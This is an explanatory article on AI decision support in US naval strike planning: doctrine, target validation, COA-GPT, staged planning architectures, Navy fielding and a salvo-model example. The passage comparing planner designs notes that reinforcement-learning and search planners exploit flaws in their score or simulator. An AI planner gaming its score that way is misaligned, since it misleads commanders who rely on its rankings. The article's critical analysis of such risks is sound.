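# AI decision support for naval strike planning and wargaming

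## How a naval strike campaign is planned and where AI advice enters

AI decision support for naval strike planning is software that helps a commander and staff work out how warships and aircraft should attack. It may sort sensor reports, estimate what an enemy intends, draft plans or rank them. Such software is called a decision-support system, meaning that it informs or recommends while a human formally decides. Some newer systems, including ones the US Navy is now fielding, rely on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to instructions. Their advice feeds into a much older planning procedure. The American version is the easiest to follow because the United States publishes a good deal of its doctrine (a force's written principles and procedures for planning and fighting).

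### Levels of war, and who decides

Military writers divide war into strategic, operational, and tactical levels. According to faculty writing in the U.S. Naval War College's *Maritime Staff Reference Guide* (2025), the president and the National Security Council set national objectives at the strategic level, and the secretary of defense turns them into military objectives. At the operational level, commanders arrange a campaign's actions in time and space. The tactical level covers battles and engagements.

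Suppose a hostile state closes a strait to merchant ships. The decision to use force to reopen the strait, and for nothing beyond that, is strategic. The operational questions are whether to clear mines before or after striking the coast, which ships to use for each task, and what to hold back for the following month. A destroyer captain makes a tactical decision when judging whether an approaching aircraft is hostile.

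A Navy command can work at more than one level. Navy doctrine counts the numbered fleets as the Navy's highest tactical commands, according to a review in CIMSEC's *Bringing Back the Fleet*. But a fleet's staff works at the operational level when its commander also serves as maritime component commander, the officer who directs the naval side of a joint campaign. The strike group, a formation of warships and aircraft often centered on an aircraft carrier, has its own commander, who reports to the fleet commander. Roughly, the fleet commander decides the sequence of operations and assigns tasks, and the strike-group commander decides how to carry them out. Tactical Training Group Pacific, a Navy school, teaches that tactical units have no role in preparing the contingency plans that headquarters write in advance. A strike group can therefore have to execute a plan whose assumptions it had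 no chance to question.

The staff does nearly all the preparation, though it formally decides very little. It works in the maritime operations center, the headquarters staff and systems through which a fleet commander plans and directs operations. One team there watches current operations, another plans for contingencies and a third works on the next phase of the campaign. The teams can be small, which explains much of the appeal of AI advice. The Marine Corps Association's *Fleet Fire Support Officer* describes a fires cell, which handles targeting, with a core of four people: a lead, two planners and the head of a cell for cruise-missile missions. Others join as needed.

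Only the commander can decide how much risk to accept. Faculty at the U.S. Naval War College add that a commander who simply says "high" or "medium" risk is acceptable has not given usable guidance. Their model is Admiral Nimitz's instruction to his subordinates before the Battle of Midway in 1942 not to expose their force to a superior enemy without a good prospect of doing the greater damage. An experienced officer can apply that instruction as written, but before a program can use it to rank plans, someone has to decide what number "a good prospect" stands for.

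### The planning process

The U.S. Navy's *NWP 5-01* (2013) sets out six planning steps: analyzing the mission, developing courses of action, wargaming them, comparing them and choosing one, writing the orders, and handing the plan over to the people who will execute it.

In mission analysis, the staff reads the order from higher headquarters and identifies the tasks it states, the tasks it implies, and the few that are essential to the mission. The commander supplies an intent, which is a short statement of the operation's purpose and desired end. Planners also list their facts and assumptions. The U.S. Naval War College teaches that a subordinate headquarters treats an assumption from above as a fact. This rule keeps planning moving, but it also means that a guess about the enemy can become a fact as it is passed down, and software that takes the order as input then receives it as one.

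The intelligence estimate runs alongside all of this and is not formally a step. Intelligence officers define the area, work out how geography and weather affect each side, assess the enemy's forces and then rank the enemy's possible actions by priority. The eventual order includes both the most likely enemy action and the most dangerous one, which often differ.

Planners then draft courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission, which the staff presents to the commander for comparison. They begin with generic ship symbols on a map and name actual units only later, so that nobody fixates on a particular ship. Every option must accomplish the mission (suitable), fit the available time and forces (feasible), justify its cost and risk and comply with the law of war (acceptable), differ in substance from the other options (distinguishable), and specify who will do what,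 where, when, how and why (complete). Judges in trials of planning software may assess only whether a course of action is viable, meaning that a force could carry it out, which is a much lower standard than passing all five tests.

The third step is a wargame, a structured exercise without real forces in which players make decisions against an opponent and see the consequences. In the staff version, each turn has a friendly action, an enemy reaction and a friendly counteraction. A red cell, a team of officers from different specialties, plays the enemy to expose gaps in the plan rather than to win. After the moves, a person or program decides what happened, which wargamers call adjudication. A plan can look good or bad depending on how this is done. The staff also notes decision points, which are events that would force the commander to choose again, and prepares the choices in advance.

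Staffs then compare the options. The U.S. Naval War College calls this comparison subjective and recommends listing advantages and disadvantages without numbers, so an AI tool that scores each option makes the kind of comparison the College advises against. The commander can accept an option, change it, merge several, or reject them all and send the planners back to the start.

Once the orders are out, the staff keeps reassessing the campaign with two kinds of measure. Measures of performance record whether the force did its task, and measures of effectiveness record whether the situation changed. In the strait, the number of mines cleared is a measure of performance, and the return of merchant traffic is a measure of effectiveness. As an early example of confusing the two, Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes the American body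 count in Vietnam, which units inflated to please superiors and which was a poor guide to the enemy's determination. In a later study, only 2 percent of American commanders thought it an effective measure. Faster computation would not have corrected the inflated reports or made the count a better guide to the enemy's determination.

### Target validation

A campaign plan sets out what a force should achieve. The force chooses which particular objects to attack through a separate targeting cycle. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides this cycle into six phases: the commander's objectives and guidance, target development, analysis of capabilities, decision and assignment of forces, mission planning and execution, and assessment.

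Target validation is the part of that cycle that checks whether a proposed target matches its records, is lawful to attack and still serves the mission. In practice it takes several steps, and the Field Artillery Association's *Combined Lethal/Nonlethal Engagement Methodology* gives their order as nomination, vetting, validation, listing and prioritization. In American usage, vetting is the review of the intelligence to check that the building or vessel is what the file describes. Validation in the narrow sense is the check that an attack would fit the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Intelligence officers answer for the evidence, a civil-military staff advises on civilians and protected sites, and a military lawyer advises on the law. The commander may delegate validation and approval of the target list, so an admiral who approves a campaign may never look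 at an individual target.

Staffs keep separate lists of what a force must not attack, or may attack only under conditions. The Eunomia Journal, a publication for civil affairs specialists, draws attention here to dual-use facilities, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Even a no-strike list needs interpretation. Germany's reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9* (2016), states that policy as well as law can put a site on the list, so attacking a listed site does not always violate the law. Software that records only whether a site is listed omits the reason, which an officer needs in order to know who could grant an exception.

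Deliberate targeting covers targets that planners already know about and have scheduled, while dynamic targeting covers those that turn up during current operations, usually within the present 24 hours. Italy's reservation to the same NATO doctrine holds that dynamic targets are the only ones for which positive identification always belongs to the execution phase. On that reading, a scheduled target can be identified long before it is struck. One question about the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, is whether the target record was still accurate on the day.

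A course of action may pass all five tests in the planning process and still contain a target that should never have been on the list. A system that ranks courses of action does not check the targets in them unless someone built it to do so and gave it current records.

### The roles AI can take

Seven roles recur in the literature, and they follow the planning process fairly closely.

| Role | Input it needs | Human judgment it informs or displaces |
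|---|---|---|
| Fusing data | Sensor tracks, reports and databases, each with its time and source | The watch officer's view of what is out there, and of which reports concern the same ship |
| Estimating enemy intentions | Enemy doctrine, past behavior, present positions | The intelligence officer's ranking of likely and dangerous enemy actions |
| Drafting options | Mission, intent, limits, available forces, the intelligence estimate | The planners' choice of what deserves the commander's time |
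| Playing the opponent | A model of enemy aims and forces, with rules for adjudication | The red cell's search for gaps |
| Ranking options | Criteria, their weights, forecasts of each outcome | The commander's trade of gain against risk |
| Explaining a ranking | A record of what actually produced the ranking | The commander's decision how far to trust it |
| Monitoring execution | Timely reports, measures of effectiveness, the plan's assumptions | The staff's sense that the plan no longer fits |

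The case for AI is strongest in data fusion, because people cannot keep up with the sensor reports. *Gaining a Cognitive Advantage* (Pineiro, 2020) describes a 2013 Marine Corps trial in which a rifle company received air and ground robots and ground sensors. Its platoon commanders detected threats quickly, but under medium to high stress the operators became overloaded, missed targets and lost track of the situation. The trial involved a land unit with equipment that is now old, and Pineiro uses it to argue for AI, but the pattern should carry over to naval strike planning. More sensors make the commander's job harder until something can combine their reports. When fusion combines reports that disagree, however, the commander no longer sees the disagreement.

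Estimates of an enemy's intentions are less well founded. Gallitelli points out that predictions from enemy doctrine or recent operations draw only on the past, so they fail when an enemy does something new, as Germany did with its mobile offensives in 1939 and Ukraine did by resisting so fiercely in 2022. Human analysts have the same problem, but they can volunteer that a case looks unfamiliar.

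The most detailed account of using AI to draft plans is fictional. Wong's *Alexa, Write my OPORD* (OPORD is short for operation order) follows a Marine lieutenant colonel whose task force must plan a counteroffensive with a language model. The model's first three courses of action are useless because they exceed the task force's authority or carry the war into the enemy's mainland. After several more hours of work on the constraints, it produces three acceptable ones, but it keeps confusing "delay," "disrupt" and "destroy," which are tasks with different effects. The story is not evidence about real systems, but it illustrates the work left to people, who must state limits that officers normally leave unsaid and read the output closely enough to catch one wrong verb.

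Simulating an opponent raises another difficulty, because a model returns the result of each move at once. Wong cites the retired Navy captain Adam Aycock and the Naval War College professor William Glenney, who object that a real commander may not see the effects of a move until several moves later, and that a competent enemy will hide or falsify them. A plan that does well in simulation may therefore depend on immediate, accurate feedback.

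Ranking is where the arithmetic comes in. Gallitelli goes through the formula of Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel and theorist of combat, which many later models resemble:

P = S × V × CEV

Here P is combat power, S is force strength, V is circumstances such as terrain and posture, and CEV is "combat effectiveness value," which covers factors such as leadership, morale and training. Strength can come from a database, but effectiveness cannot, so Dupuy derived it from past battles by dividing the ratio of the two sides' actual results by the ratio of their calculated power. If two forces have equal calculated power and one achieves twice the result, its relative CEV is 2. CEV is therefore whatever the rest of the formula does not explain, and a planner who uses it for the next battle assumes it will stay the same. South African researchers also found mathematical discrepancies in the method.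 However, Gallitelli cites Christopher Lawrence's work on 752 battles between 1904 and 1991, which supports the usefulness of force ratios and casualty estimates. A ranking built on such ratios can be informative about the average battle and still mislead a commander about a particular one.

An explanation helps only if it describes what the ranking depended on. A language model can write a fluent justification for a score that another program computed, or for an answer it reached in a way nobody can inspect. That justification gives the commander a reason to believe the ranking whether or not it is right.

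Monitoring depends on reports getting through. In Wong's story, several mobile missile batteries escape because the system never updates its picture, possibly due to jamming. Later, fake social media posts distort its estimate of battle damage until an intelligence officer compares them with satellite images and reports from human sources. She can correct the estimate because she has sources that the system had not already processed for her.

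### Why the sea is different

Much of the writing on AI and military planning comes from armies, whose targets often stay where they are, but ships move. A hypothetical ship that moves at 15 knots and was last seen three hours ago could be anywhere within 45 nautical miles of that sighting, a circle of about 6,400 square nautical miles. After six hours the circle covers about 25,000, because doubling the delay quadruples the area. A position without a time attached is therefore nearly useless, and an untidy picture that distinguishes old contacts from new ones is better than a fused picture that shows both with the same symbol.

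Most of the other ships in that circle may be neutral. Freedom of navigation gives merchant vessels of every flag a right to be there, even while two navies fight nearby. Ships must therefore be identified continuously, and an error in fusing tracks can cause a tanker to be mistaken for a target.

Distance means that forces take longer to arrive and mistaken moves take longer to undo. It also makes forces dependent on communications that an enemy will try to cut. Pineiro reports that a 2016 Marine Corps experiment led to the conclusion that dispersed units might not be able to rely on a higher headquarters for daily intelligence. Ships could likewise lose access to an AI system that runs ashore. A system aboard ship keeps working when the link fails, but its data become increasingly out of date, and its recommendations may look the same as those based on current data.

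Ships and weapons are also scarce, and a commander may need the same ones now, for a simultaneous mission, and again later. Missions can depend on each other, as when a force that hunts submarines needs another ship to defend it against missiles, and a ship that does several jobs at once does them with varying effectiveness. In *Considerations for Cross Domain/Mission Resource Allocation and Replanning*, Johnson, Green and colleagues (2022) at the Naval Postgraduate School modeled a decision aid that would weigh these competing needs and replan as conditions changed. The aid was a design and had not been built as a working product. A computer suits this task because no staff can hold all the combinations in mind, but the best allocation depends on how much next week's mission is worth compared with today's, which is again for the fleet commander to judge.

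### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Wong mentions the Phalanx gun system, an automated warship defense that for more than four decades has been able to detect, track and engage incoming threats and then assess the result. The commander decides whether to switch it on. A decision-support system only recommends actions, and the commander is supposed to decide each time whether to take them.

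The same software can advise a commander or make decisions itself. Wong's fictional planner offers to adjust the degree of automation to the admiral's wishes, and the admiral later lets the model run missile defenses. A real proposal that Wong describes, from the naval theorists Harrison Schramm and Bryan Clark, goes further. A commander would publish tasks and constraints, units would in effect bid for the tasks, and a control system would pick the winning bid and direct those forces to begin. The commander would therefore not decide who attacks or when.

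Human approval can also become less meaningful without any change to the software. Suppose a watch team receives 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, which leaves two minutes for each. If examining the underlying evidence properly takes ten minutes, the team can do so for at most 48, a fifth of the total, and must approve or refuse the rest by relying on the machine's output. These conditions encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag. The records would show a human decision on every recommendation, but the team would have made at least four-fifths of those decisions without properly examining the evidence.

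A commander may have less choice than he appears to, even in a single decision made without time pressure. At the end of the planning in Wong's story, the admiral says he will follow the planning team's recommendation, and deliberately doesn't call it the machine's. He is right that the recommendation is formally the team's, but all three options he was given came from the model.

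## How AI systems draft courses of action, and what the US Navy is fielding

Armed forces rarely publish how their planning software works, so it is easiest to see how a machine drafts options in research systems. COA-GPT (COA is short for course of action) is a useful example because its paper, *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024), includes the instructions given to the model as well as the results. Goecks and Waytowich, who work at the US Army Research Laboratory, used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that are now several generations old and planned for a land battle, but a newer model in a naval headquarters would probably go through much the same steps.

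### COA-GPT, from order to plan

The process starts with a system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before any user input. In it, the researchers assign the model the role of a commander's assistant and list two permitted commands. One sends a unit to a point on the map, fighting whatever it meets on the way, and the other sends it to attack a particular enemy unit. The model must give every friendly unit one command. The prompt also includes a few sentences of doctrine, which only name six forms of maneuver, four offensive tasks and three defensive ones. They don't explain when a flank attack is wiser than a frontal one, so the model has to rely on its training for that.

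Next the staff enters the mission. In the test, the friendly force had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective on the far side. A short paragraph described the terrain and gave the coordinates of four bridges. Each unit, friendly or hostile, was listed on a line of data with a number, a type and a position. A second version of the system also took a satellite image with the forces drawn on it. Both the list of hostile units and their positions were complete and exact, which no fleet commander can expect in practice.

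The model then writes a plan with a name, a short description of the strategy and a command for each unit. Software turns the commands into arrows on a map. The template includes an explanation of why the plan is suitable, feasible, acceptable and distinguishable, which are four of the five tests that American planners apply. The fifth, completeness, is reduced to a rule that every unit has a command, so a "complete" plan need not specify when anything happens. The explanation comes before the commands in the template, and a language model produces text in order, so it writes that the plan is feasible before it writes the commands.

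The commander can ask for changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the plan. In the published workflow, COA-GPT simulates the plan and reports the results only after the commander approves the final version. The Navy's planning process, by contrast, puts the wargame before the choice so that the commander can use its results. Nothing technical prevents a staff from running COA-GPT's simulation earlier.

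The sample plan in the prompt also mistakenly uses a command that is not one of the two permitted, and gives the aviation unit an order under the infantry unit's number. Goecks and Waytowich report no harm from these errors, but the system uses the same prompt for every plan it drafts, so anyone who fields such a system should proofread its prompt as carefully as an operation order.

### What the test measured

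Goecks and Waytowich ran the plans in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game modified to resemble a ground battle, with sixteen friendly units against seventeen hostile ones. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy and could not change its plan in response to the attacker's. Enemy units took up fixed positions at the three main crossings and fired on whatever came within range, while their one aviation unit flew a set patrol route.

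A plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and 10 for each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and 10 for each retreat over a bridge. Trading one friendly unit for one enemy unit therefore leaves the score unchanged, though few commanders would accept such trades as a general rule. The published scoring also lists no points for seizing the objective, which was the mission, so in campaign assessment terms the score is mostly a measure of performance.

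Without feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than the learning programs earlier researchers had trained for the same scenario. The version that also used an image scored about the same as those programs. After feedback, the best version averaged 3.4 percent below a human expert who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. However, COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods, even after feedback. The human expert lost the fewest friendly units and destroyed the most enemy units.

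Goecks and Waytowich suggest that the losses may come from coarse control. COA-GPT gave each unit one command at the start, which the unit followed for the whole battle, while the human and the learning programs could change their commands throughout. That is plausible, but it also means the comparison is between a human who planned and fought and a system that only planned.

The 50 simulation runs for each version are also worth little more than five. The researchers generated five plans per version and simulated each one ten times, but the game is mostly deterministic, so repeating a plan adds little information.

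The researchers wrote two feedback instructions in advance and applied them to every plan in the same order, rather than having a commander react to each plan. The first directed both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation. The second specified which unit should take one of the bridges and how to divide the rest of the force. Average scores rose and varied less. Much of that gain must have come from the tactical content of the instructions, and plans that all receive the same instructions tend to look alike. The more encouraging result for a staff is that the model carried out the second instruction without undoing the first.

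COA-GPT's clearest advantage is speed. It wrote a plan within seconds, while the strongest of the learning programs needed 112,000 simulated battles of training. Goecks and Waytowich add that it can adapt to new terrain and forces without retraining, which follows from the design, though they tested it on only one map. They also conclude that its plans match the commander's intent, but no commander rated the plans, and the test recorded only points and casualties. Human judges have assessed machine-made options in other work, such as the US Air Force's DASH trials.

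### A technique for each planning stage

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose splitting the planning process into stages and picking a technique for each, instead of asking one model for a whole plan. The three work at South Korea's defense ministry, Inha University and the country's Agency for Defense Development.

A language model extracts the purpose and the stated and implied tasks from higher headquarters' order. Simple rules are enough for a first look at the area of operations. Map software then separates the terrain into layers, image-recognition models process photographs and video, and recurrent neural networks, which suit sequential data, process the stream of sensor readings. A generative model uses enemy doctrine, the terrain and the units already observed to estimate where the unobserved enemy units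 are. Other models propose courses of action. An AI-run wargame then plays each one against the most likely enemy action, estimates its chance of success and its losses, and recommends one.

Dividing the work into stages makes mistakes easier to trace. If the recommendation looks odd, an officer can check whether the software misread the order or misplaced the enemy. But errors in one stage carry into the next. If five stages are each right 95 percent of the time, their errors are independent and nobody catches them, the whole chain is right about 77 percent of the time. Park and colleagues ask for the greatest precision in mission analysis, the first stage.

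Their enemy map marks observed units with solid lines and units the model has inferred with dashed lines, a practice worth copying. But the map is then an input to the wargame, where the distinction matters most, and the distinction is lost unless the simulation also treats the two kinds of unit differently. The model's inferences would be weaker at sea, because open water limits where a unit can be much less than ridges and roads do on land. Wargaming against only the most likely enemy action is another weakness, because American planners also include the most dangerous one in the order.

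Park and colleagues tested none of this and leave validation to future work. Their worked example is a battalion securing a hill and a road. Their claim that current AI can generate all possible options once it has the right data cannot be literally true of a campaign. There are nearly 10 million ways to assign ten ships to five tasks, even before considering timing. A program has to leave out most of them, and the commander would want to know what criteria it used.

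### Three designs, and what each can explain

Planners of this kind come in three basic designs, which differ a good deal in what they can offer a commander who asks why.

A language model offers a written rationale, but whether that rationale is faithful to the way the plan came about needs separate testing.

A reinforcement-learning program plays a simulated battle many times and adjusts itself to raise its score. The strongest of the AI systems compared with COA-GPT was trained this way, starting from one recorded human game that its designers turned into a graded series of lessons. The trained program is a large set of numbers that converts a situation into an order without giving reasons in words. Operators can replay its battles, or change one feature of the situation and see whether the order changes. A search program instead tries out moves and replies in the simulator and keeps the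 best line of play, so it can at least show the predicted enemy reply. Both kinds of program will exploit whatever the score rewards, such as trading units one for one.

In the third design, optimization under written constraints, people state the problem as mathematics and a solver finds the best answer that the rules allow. The allocation aid that Johnson and colleagues modeled at the Naval Postgraduate School addresses a problem of this type. In a simple version, x(i,j) equals 1 if ship i takes task j and 0 otherwise, and v(i,j) is the value that the staff places on that pairing. The solver then maximizes

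sum of v(i,j) × x(i,j)

on condition that each ship takes one task and each task gets one ship.

Suppose a solver must assign two invented ships, one to escort a carrier and the other to clear mines. Ship A scores 8 points as an escort and 6 clearing mines, and ship B scores 7 and 2. Using A as the escort, the job it does best, yields 8 + 2 = 10. Sending A to clear mines yields 6 + 7 = 13, so the solver chooses that plan. If the staff then adds a rule that A must escort the carrier, the best total falls to 10, and the solver can report that the rule lowered it by 3 points. A commander can then waive the rule or decide that it is worth the loss. But an officer chose the 8 and the 6, and the solver cannot explain those scores.

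| Design | What people must supply | What it can show about its output | Characteristic weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Mission, forces and doctrine in words | A written rationale, which may not reflect how the plan arose | Fluent plans that break a limit nobody stated |
| Reinforcement learning or search | A simulator and a score | Replays and scores, and for search the enemy replies it considered | Plans that exploit flaws in the simulator or the score |
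| Optimization | Numerical values and every constraint | Which constraints limited the answer, and at what cost | Plans that ignore whatever nobody wrote down |

A designer can combine the three, using a language model to translate an order into constraints, a solver to find a plan and a simulator to test it. This looks like the most sensible arrangement for strike planning, because the solver would enforce its rules no matter how fluent the language model was. An officer would still have to check the translation, since the solver would apply a wrong constraint as given and solve a different problem from the one in the order.

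### How doctrine gets in, and how it misleads

COA-GPT receives its doctrine in the prompt, where anyone can read exactly what the model was given. Another method is retrieval, in which software searches a library for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. A contributor to CIMSEC proposes this for the technical manuals of nuclear-powered ships. A fairly small model, with about 10 billion parameters, would search version-controlled reactor manuals by meaning instead of by exact words. The contributor goes too far in claiming that this removes the danger of hallucination, in which a model confidently makes false statements. The search can still fetch the wrong passage, and the model can misstate the right one. But the software can display the passage next to the answer so that a sailor can compare the two.

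Developers can also build doctrine into a model through training, as Park and colleagues propose for enemy doctrine. The doctrine is then encoded in the model's weights, so nobody can look up the paragraph behind a recommendation.

The oldest method is to program doctrine as fixed rules. Park and colleagues cite 1982 research on assessing military situations with expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. In the same decade, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, brought expert systems to the Pacific Fleet's headquarters through its Fleet Command Center Battle Management Program, so American fleet planners had machine advice long before language models. Fixed rules are brittle because someone has to foresee every case, but they are easy to inspect, which is why Park and colleagues still want them used alongside other methods.

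Doctrine can be out of date whether a model retrieves it or learned it in training. In January 2026 Admiral Daryl Caudle, the chief of naval operations, announced in the U.S. Navy's *C-NOte #4* (2026) that the Navy would bring back the "Battle Group" and fight under a new warfighting concept. A model that learned from older publications would organize the fleet in the older way, and its plan would still look professional. If the model retrieves doctrine from a set of documents, staff can fix this by adding the new document and removing the old one, but a model trained on the old doctrine is harder to correct.

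Software can also retrieve a rule without its exceptions. It might, for instance, find NATO's rule on no-strike lists but miss Germany's reservation to it, with no sign that anything is missing. An optimizer given a rule without its exceptions applies it as a constraint in every case, including those the rule's drafters meant to exempt.

A planning model that favors the textbook answer is also easier to predict, because an opponent can read published doctrine and may be able to run a similar model on it. Caudle's message calls for operations that confuse and delay an adversary, which is harder to do with predictable plans. A staff could get a rough idea of how strong this tendency is in current models by generating the same plan 20 times and counting how many of the results differ in substance.

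Finally, an AI planner may draft plans in which the enemy fights like American forces. COA-GPT's prompt contains US Army doctrine but nothing about how the other side fights. Park and colleagues say that one model could plan for both sides if it has learned enemy doctrine. If it has seen little of that doctrine, its plans will presumably reflect the most common material in its training data, which is likely to be American for a model trained on public English text. Even a model that has learned enemy doctrine well can be wrong, because an enemy can depart from it. A red cell should catch such mistakes, but it is likely to miss them if it uses the same model as the planners.

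### What the Navy has fielded and what it has announced

On April 20, 2026, at the Sea-Air-Space naval exposition in Maryland, two admirals discussed AI in the Navy's maritime operations centers. *U.S. Navy embedding AI into Maritime Operations Centers, admiral says* (Taylor, 2026) quotes Vice Admiral Mike Vernazza, who commands Naval Information Forces, as promising that "we'll create a powerful human-machine team" to anticipate an adversary's actions and recommend the best courses of action. GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy's Push for Resilient, AI-Enabled Command Centers* (2026) reports that Rear Admiral Susan BryerJoyner, the director of warfighting integration on the staff of the chief of naval operations, said AI applications were already active in the centers in three areas: making sense of large amounts of data, generating courses of action, and exchanges between machines that set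 off rapid automated sequences.

Both can be right if a few centers use early tools while the Navy prepares something more general. This fits the method BryerJoyner describes, in which small teams work with fleet commanders on one problem at a time and the Navy considers how to spread a solution once it works. In July, Collins (2026) still wrote in *Why the Navy Wants AI & Other Advanced Tech in MOCs*, a trade article promoting an industry event, that the Navy "plans to introduce" AI into the ten centers.

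A senior officer has said that course-of-action generation is in use somewhere in the Navy. Her remarks, as reported, do not include the name of the system, the centers that have it, or any results. The system could be anything from a language model that drafts full options to a tool that models a few responses to an enemy move, and GovCIO Media's wording is closer to the second. In the third area, if one machine's output sets off another machine's action, the system may no longer be decision support, depending on where in the sequence a person has to approve.

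In GovCIO Media's *Inside the Navy’s Push for Trustworthy AI at the Tactical Edge*, BryerJoyner names hallucinations as a top priority and says that staff must understand how the software develops its recommendations. That is harder with the language model than with the other two designs.

The Navy's Fighting Instructions of February 2026 introduce "Delegated Autonomy Levels," which belong to the Enhanced Mission Command Framework. Caudle's January message says that framework "aligns delegated autonomy level to demonstrated situational competency." Mission command is the long-standing practice of giving subordinates a purpose and letting them choose how to achieve it, so the phrase probably means that a unit earns more freedom of action by showing that it can handle the situation. However, the message does not specify whose competency counts, and it also envisages autonomous systems in the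 same formations. The levels could therefore apply to software, but it would be a mistake to cite them as permission for software to decide.

Thunderforge is the best-known American project for planning above the level of the fleet. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced it in March 2025, with Scale AI as the lead company and Anduril and Microsoft as partners. Defense One (2025) reported that the system would combine language models, simulations and wargames played by software agents. The Indo-Pacific and European commands would get it first, to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theater and make strategic assessments. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) described it as a prototype, and DefenseScoop (2025) reported that it would spread through the armed forces only if it met expectations.

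A later report, Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise*, describes Indo-Pacific Command's plan to use its Thunderforge work in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said at an event hosted by Scale AI that this was the first time the command had used such tools. An exercise is a sensible place to try out a planner, but this trial does not establish that any command relies on Thunderforge for real plans. Fleet commanders still have reason to follow the project, because a plan made at Indo-Pacific Command would reach them as an order, and they must treat its assumptions as facts.

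Progress may depend more on data than on models. *Beyond Targeting*, by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that the first priority in scaling up AI decision support is to make the necessary data digitally available, and that the main obstacles are bureaucratic. If ship readiness or fuel stocks are stored in a system that the planning software cannot read, the software will either plan without them or use the figures an officer last entered. CSET's second recommendation is to learn from the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, where operators and software engineers develop the tools together.

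### Planning when the link fails

In *What a Destroyer XO Should Demand from Onboard AI in 2027*, published in July 2026, Babick sets out what a destroyer's executive officer, the second in command, should require of an AI system. It should run entirely on the ship's own hardware, show the reasoning and source data behind its output, leave the ship's networks undisturbed, measurably reduce the crew's workload, and fail "loudly enough" for the watch to notice. Babick wants the system on board because a ship may be unable to reach a planner ashore. Bandwidth is limited even in routine steaming, satellites are not always in view, and an enemy may jam the link. A ship may also keep silent on purpose, because its transmissions can reveal where it is.

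Babick is a retired naval officer who works for EdgeRunner and has experience putting AI on local hardware at sea, so his main demand suits his line of business. His argument is still sound, because a fleet at war has to expect to lose its communications links.

His examples are maintenance, log summaries, emergency procedures and training, and he does not discuss strike planning. He says the system should work offline "without degradation," which a maintenance tool can do because the engines and their logs are on board. A course-of-action planner cannot meet that standard, since much of the data it needs about the enemy and other friendly ships arrives over the link.

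A planning program should warn its users about outdated inputs as well as crashes, because it can run without error on a position report from last night. It should show the age of each important input and mark any option that depends on a report older than a limit the staff has set. When too many inputs pass that limit, it should stop ranking the options, because a ranking based on old positions is worse than none.

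The Navy's own answer is what BryerJoyner calls a resilient cloud, in which computers on site keep applications and data available until the center can reconnect. Captain Christi Montgomery, chief of staff of Naval Information Forces, also described portable operations centers, ranging from a few cases that fit on an aircraft to seven shipping containers. The Navy was still discussing how many to buy, what they would cost and how to use them. If several centers plan separately, two staffs with identical software but different data could assign the same destroyer to different tasks and not find out until the link came back. Before the link fails, the centers would need a rule for whose plan prevails.

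Hardware does not solve what Babick calls the dependency trap, in which sailors can no longer perform without the tool. He cites satellite navigation, which eroded the fleet's skill in navigating by the stars within a generation. The Navy is still trying to recover that skill. Before any AI tool comes aboard, he wants the executive officer to ask which manual processes remain if it fails, whether the watch has trained to work without it, and whether the crew's knowledge has moved into the software. For a planning staff, the equivalent skill is drafting a course of action from a blank map, and people who only edit a machine's drafts will get little practice at it. If a unit earns autonomy under the Navy's new framework by demonstrating competency with planning software running, it may be given the most freedom in the conditions where that software is missing or out of date. The Navy should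 therefore also test units with the software switched off.

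## A worked example of how intelligence errors change a recommendation

A planning program can recommend the wrong plan because one input is wrong, even when the link works, the staff is practiced and the arithmetic is correct. Two small calculations with invented numbers show how this happens.

### The salvo model

The first calculation uses the salvo model, the textbook equation for an exchange of missiles between two groups of ships. In *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (1992), Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, used it to compare ship designs. Wills (2022) writes that it has since become a standard way of understanding combat with cruise missiles. In words, it is:

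ships lost = (shots arriving − shots stopped) / hits needed per ship

The result cannot fall below zero or exceed the number of ships present. In symbols, the losses of side B are

ΔB = (αA − zB) / x

Here A is the number of attacking ships and α is the number of well-aimed shots each one fires in a salvo. B is the number of defending ships, z is the number of incoming shots each defender stops, and x is the number of hits needed to put one defender out of action. A second equation with the roles reversed gives the attackers' losses. "Lost" means out of action for the rest of the battle, not necessarily sunk.

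The equation assumes that all the ships on one side are identical, that shots spread evenly over their targets, and that defenders stop every shot up to their limit and none beyond it. It also assumes that damage grows in proportion to hits, that both sides are within range of each other, and that there are no merchant ships. Hughes reports that Jeffrey Cares, a thesis student at the school, compared the model with 275 battles in a Navy computer wargame. Cares traced the main differences to ships aiming at the same targets and firing more shots than the attack needed.

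Hughes did not offer the model as a way to predict battles. Another of the school's students, Thomas Beall, tested similar simple models on 14 battles from the two world wars. The models matched what happened fairly well when Beall supplied the facts of each battle, such as which ships fired, when they opened fire and how often they hit. Hughes argues that without those facts even a complex model would fail, because the analyst would not know what to put into it. A planning staff never has those facts in advance, and a more detailed simulation does not supply them.

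### An average that hides a failure

Suppose three ships fire 4 shots each, 12 in all, at three defending ships, and a single hit disables a defender. The intelligence staff knows that the three defenders carry the same defensive system but not how many shots it can stop. It estimates a 50% chance that the system stops 1 shot per ship and a 50% chance that it stops 4.

| Shots each defender stops | Shots stopped in total | Shots that get through | Defenders disabled |
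|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| 2.5 (the average) | 7.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

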